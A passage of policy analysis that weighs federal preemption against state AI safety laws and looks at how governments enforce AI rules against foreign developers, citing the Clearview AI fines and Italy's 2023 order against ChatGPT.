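One argument for a single national rule is that developers sell the same model throughout the country, so if one large state restricts how a company trains a model, people everywhere get the restricted version, including those whose own legislators rejected the restriction. Another is that no state can match the federal government's classified information and testers, which are needed to judge threats such as cyberattacks.

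The complaint that state rules conflict is less persuasive for now. KPMG suggests that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois could become a national standard in practice. A company can also meet different reporting deadlines by following the shortest one.

CSIS argues for a state role, describing states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. The states have already shown which proposals can pass.

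It will be hard to tell whether the state laws improve safety, though, because the same few companies have to obey all of them. Nobody will be able to compare audited developers in Illinois with unaudited ones in California. If incidents fall after 2028, the cause could be the audits, another state's law or better technology. Regulators can still learn from the laws whether auditors get the records they need, what audits cost and which definitions companies exploit. Congress would need to know all of that before writing its own law.

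A strong federal law would be better than fifty separate state laws, but freezing state laws without imposing federal duties would remove the few binding rules that exist. Congress could avoid this by overriding state laws only on subjects that federal law covers. For example, a federal rule on incident reports would replace the state reporting deadlines, but Illinois's audit requirement would stay in force until Congress passed its own.

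### Developers based elsewhere

Most leading American developers are headquartered in California, so its attorney general has clear jurisdiction over them. Other states can usually sue a company that deliberately sells to their residents, and large developers often have offices or customers there.

The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. A developer outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact but doesn't guarantee that they can collect a fine.

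European authorities have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU. They fined it more than €90 million in total under privacy law between 2022 and 2024. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce them either.

Blocking a company's access to users works better than trying to seize its assets. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it wanted to keep its Italian users. It switched off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

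A government can also put pressure on companies within its borders, such as app stores, cloud providers and businesses that build a foreign model into their products. None of these measures does much to control a model whose weights are already online.

Enforcing rules against foreign companies can also cause political disputes. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The EU, with about 450 million people, can withstand such a dispute better than a small country acting alone. If a country of five million blocks a model, the developer loses few customers, but local businesses lose a tool that their foreign competitors can still use.
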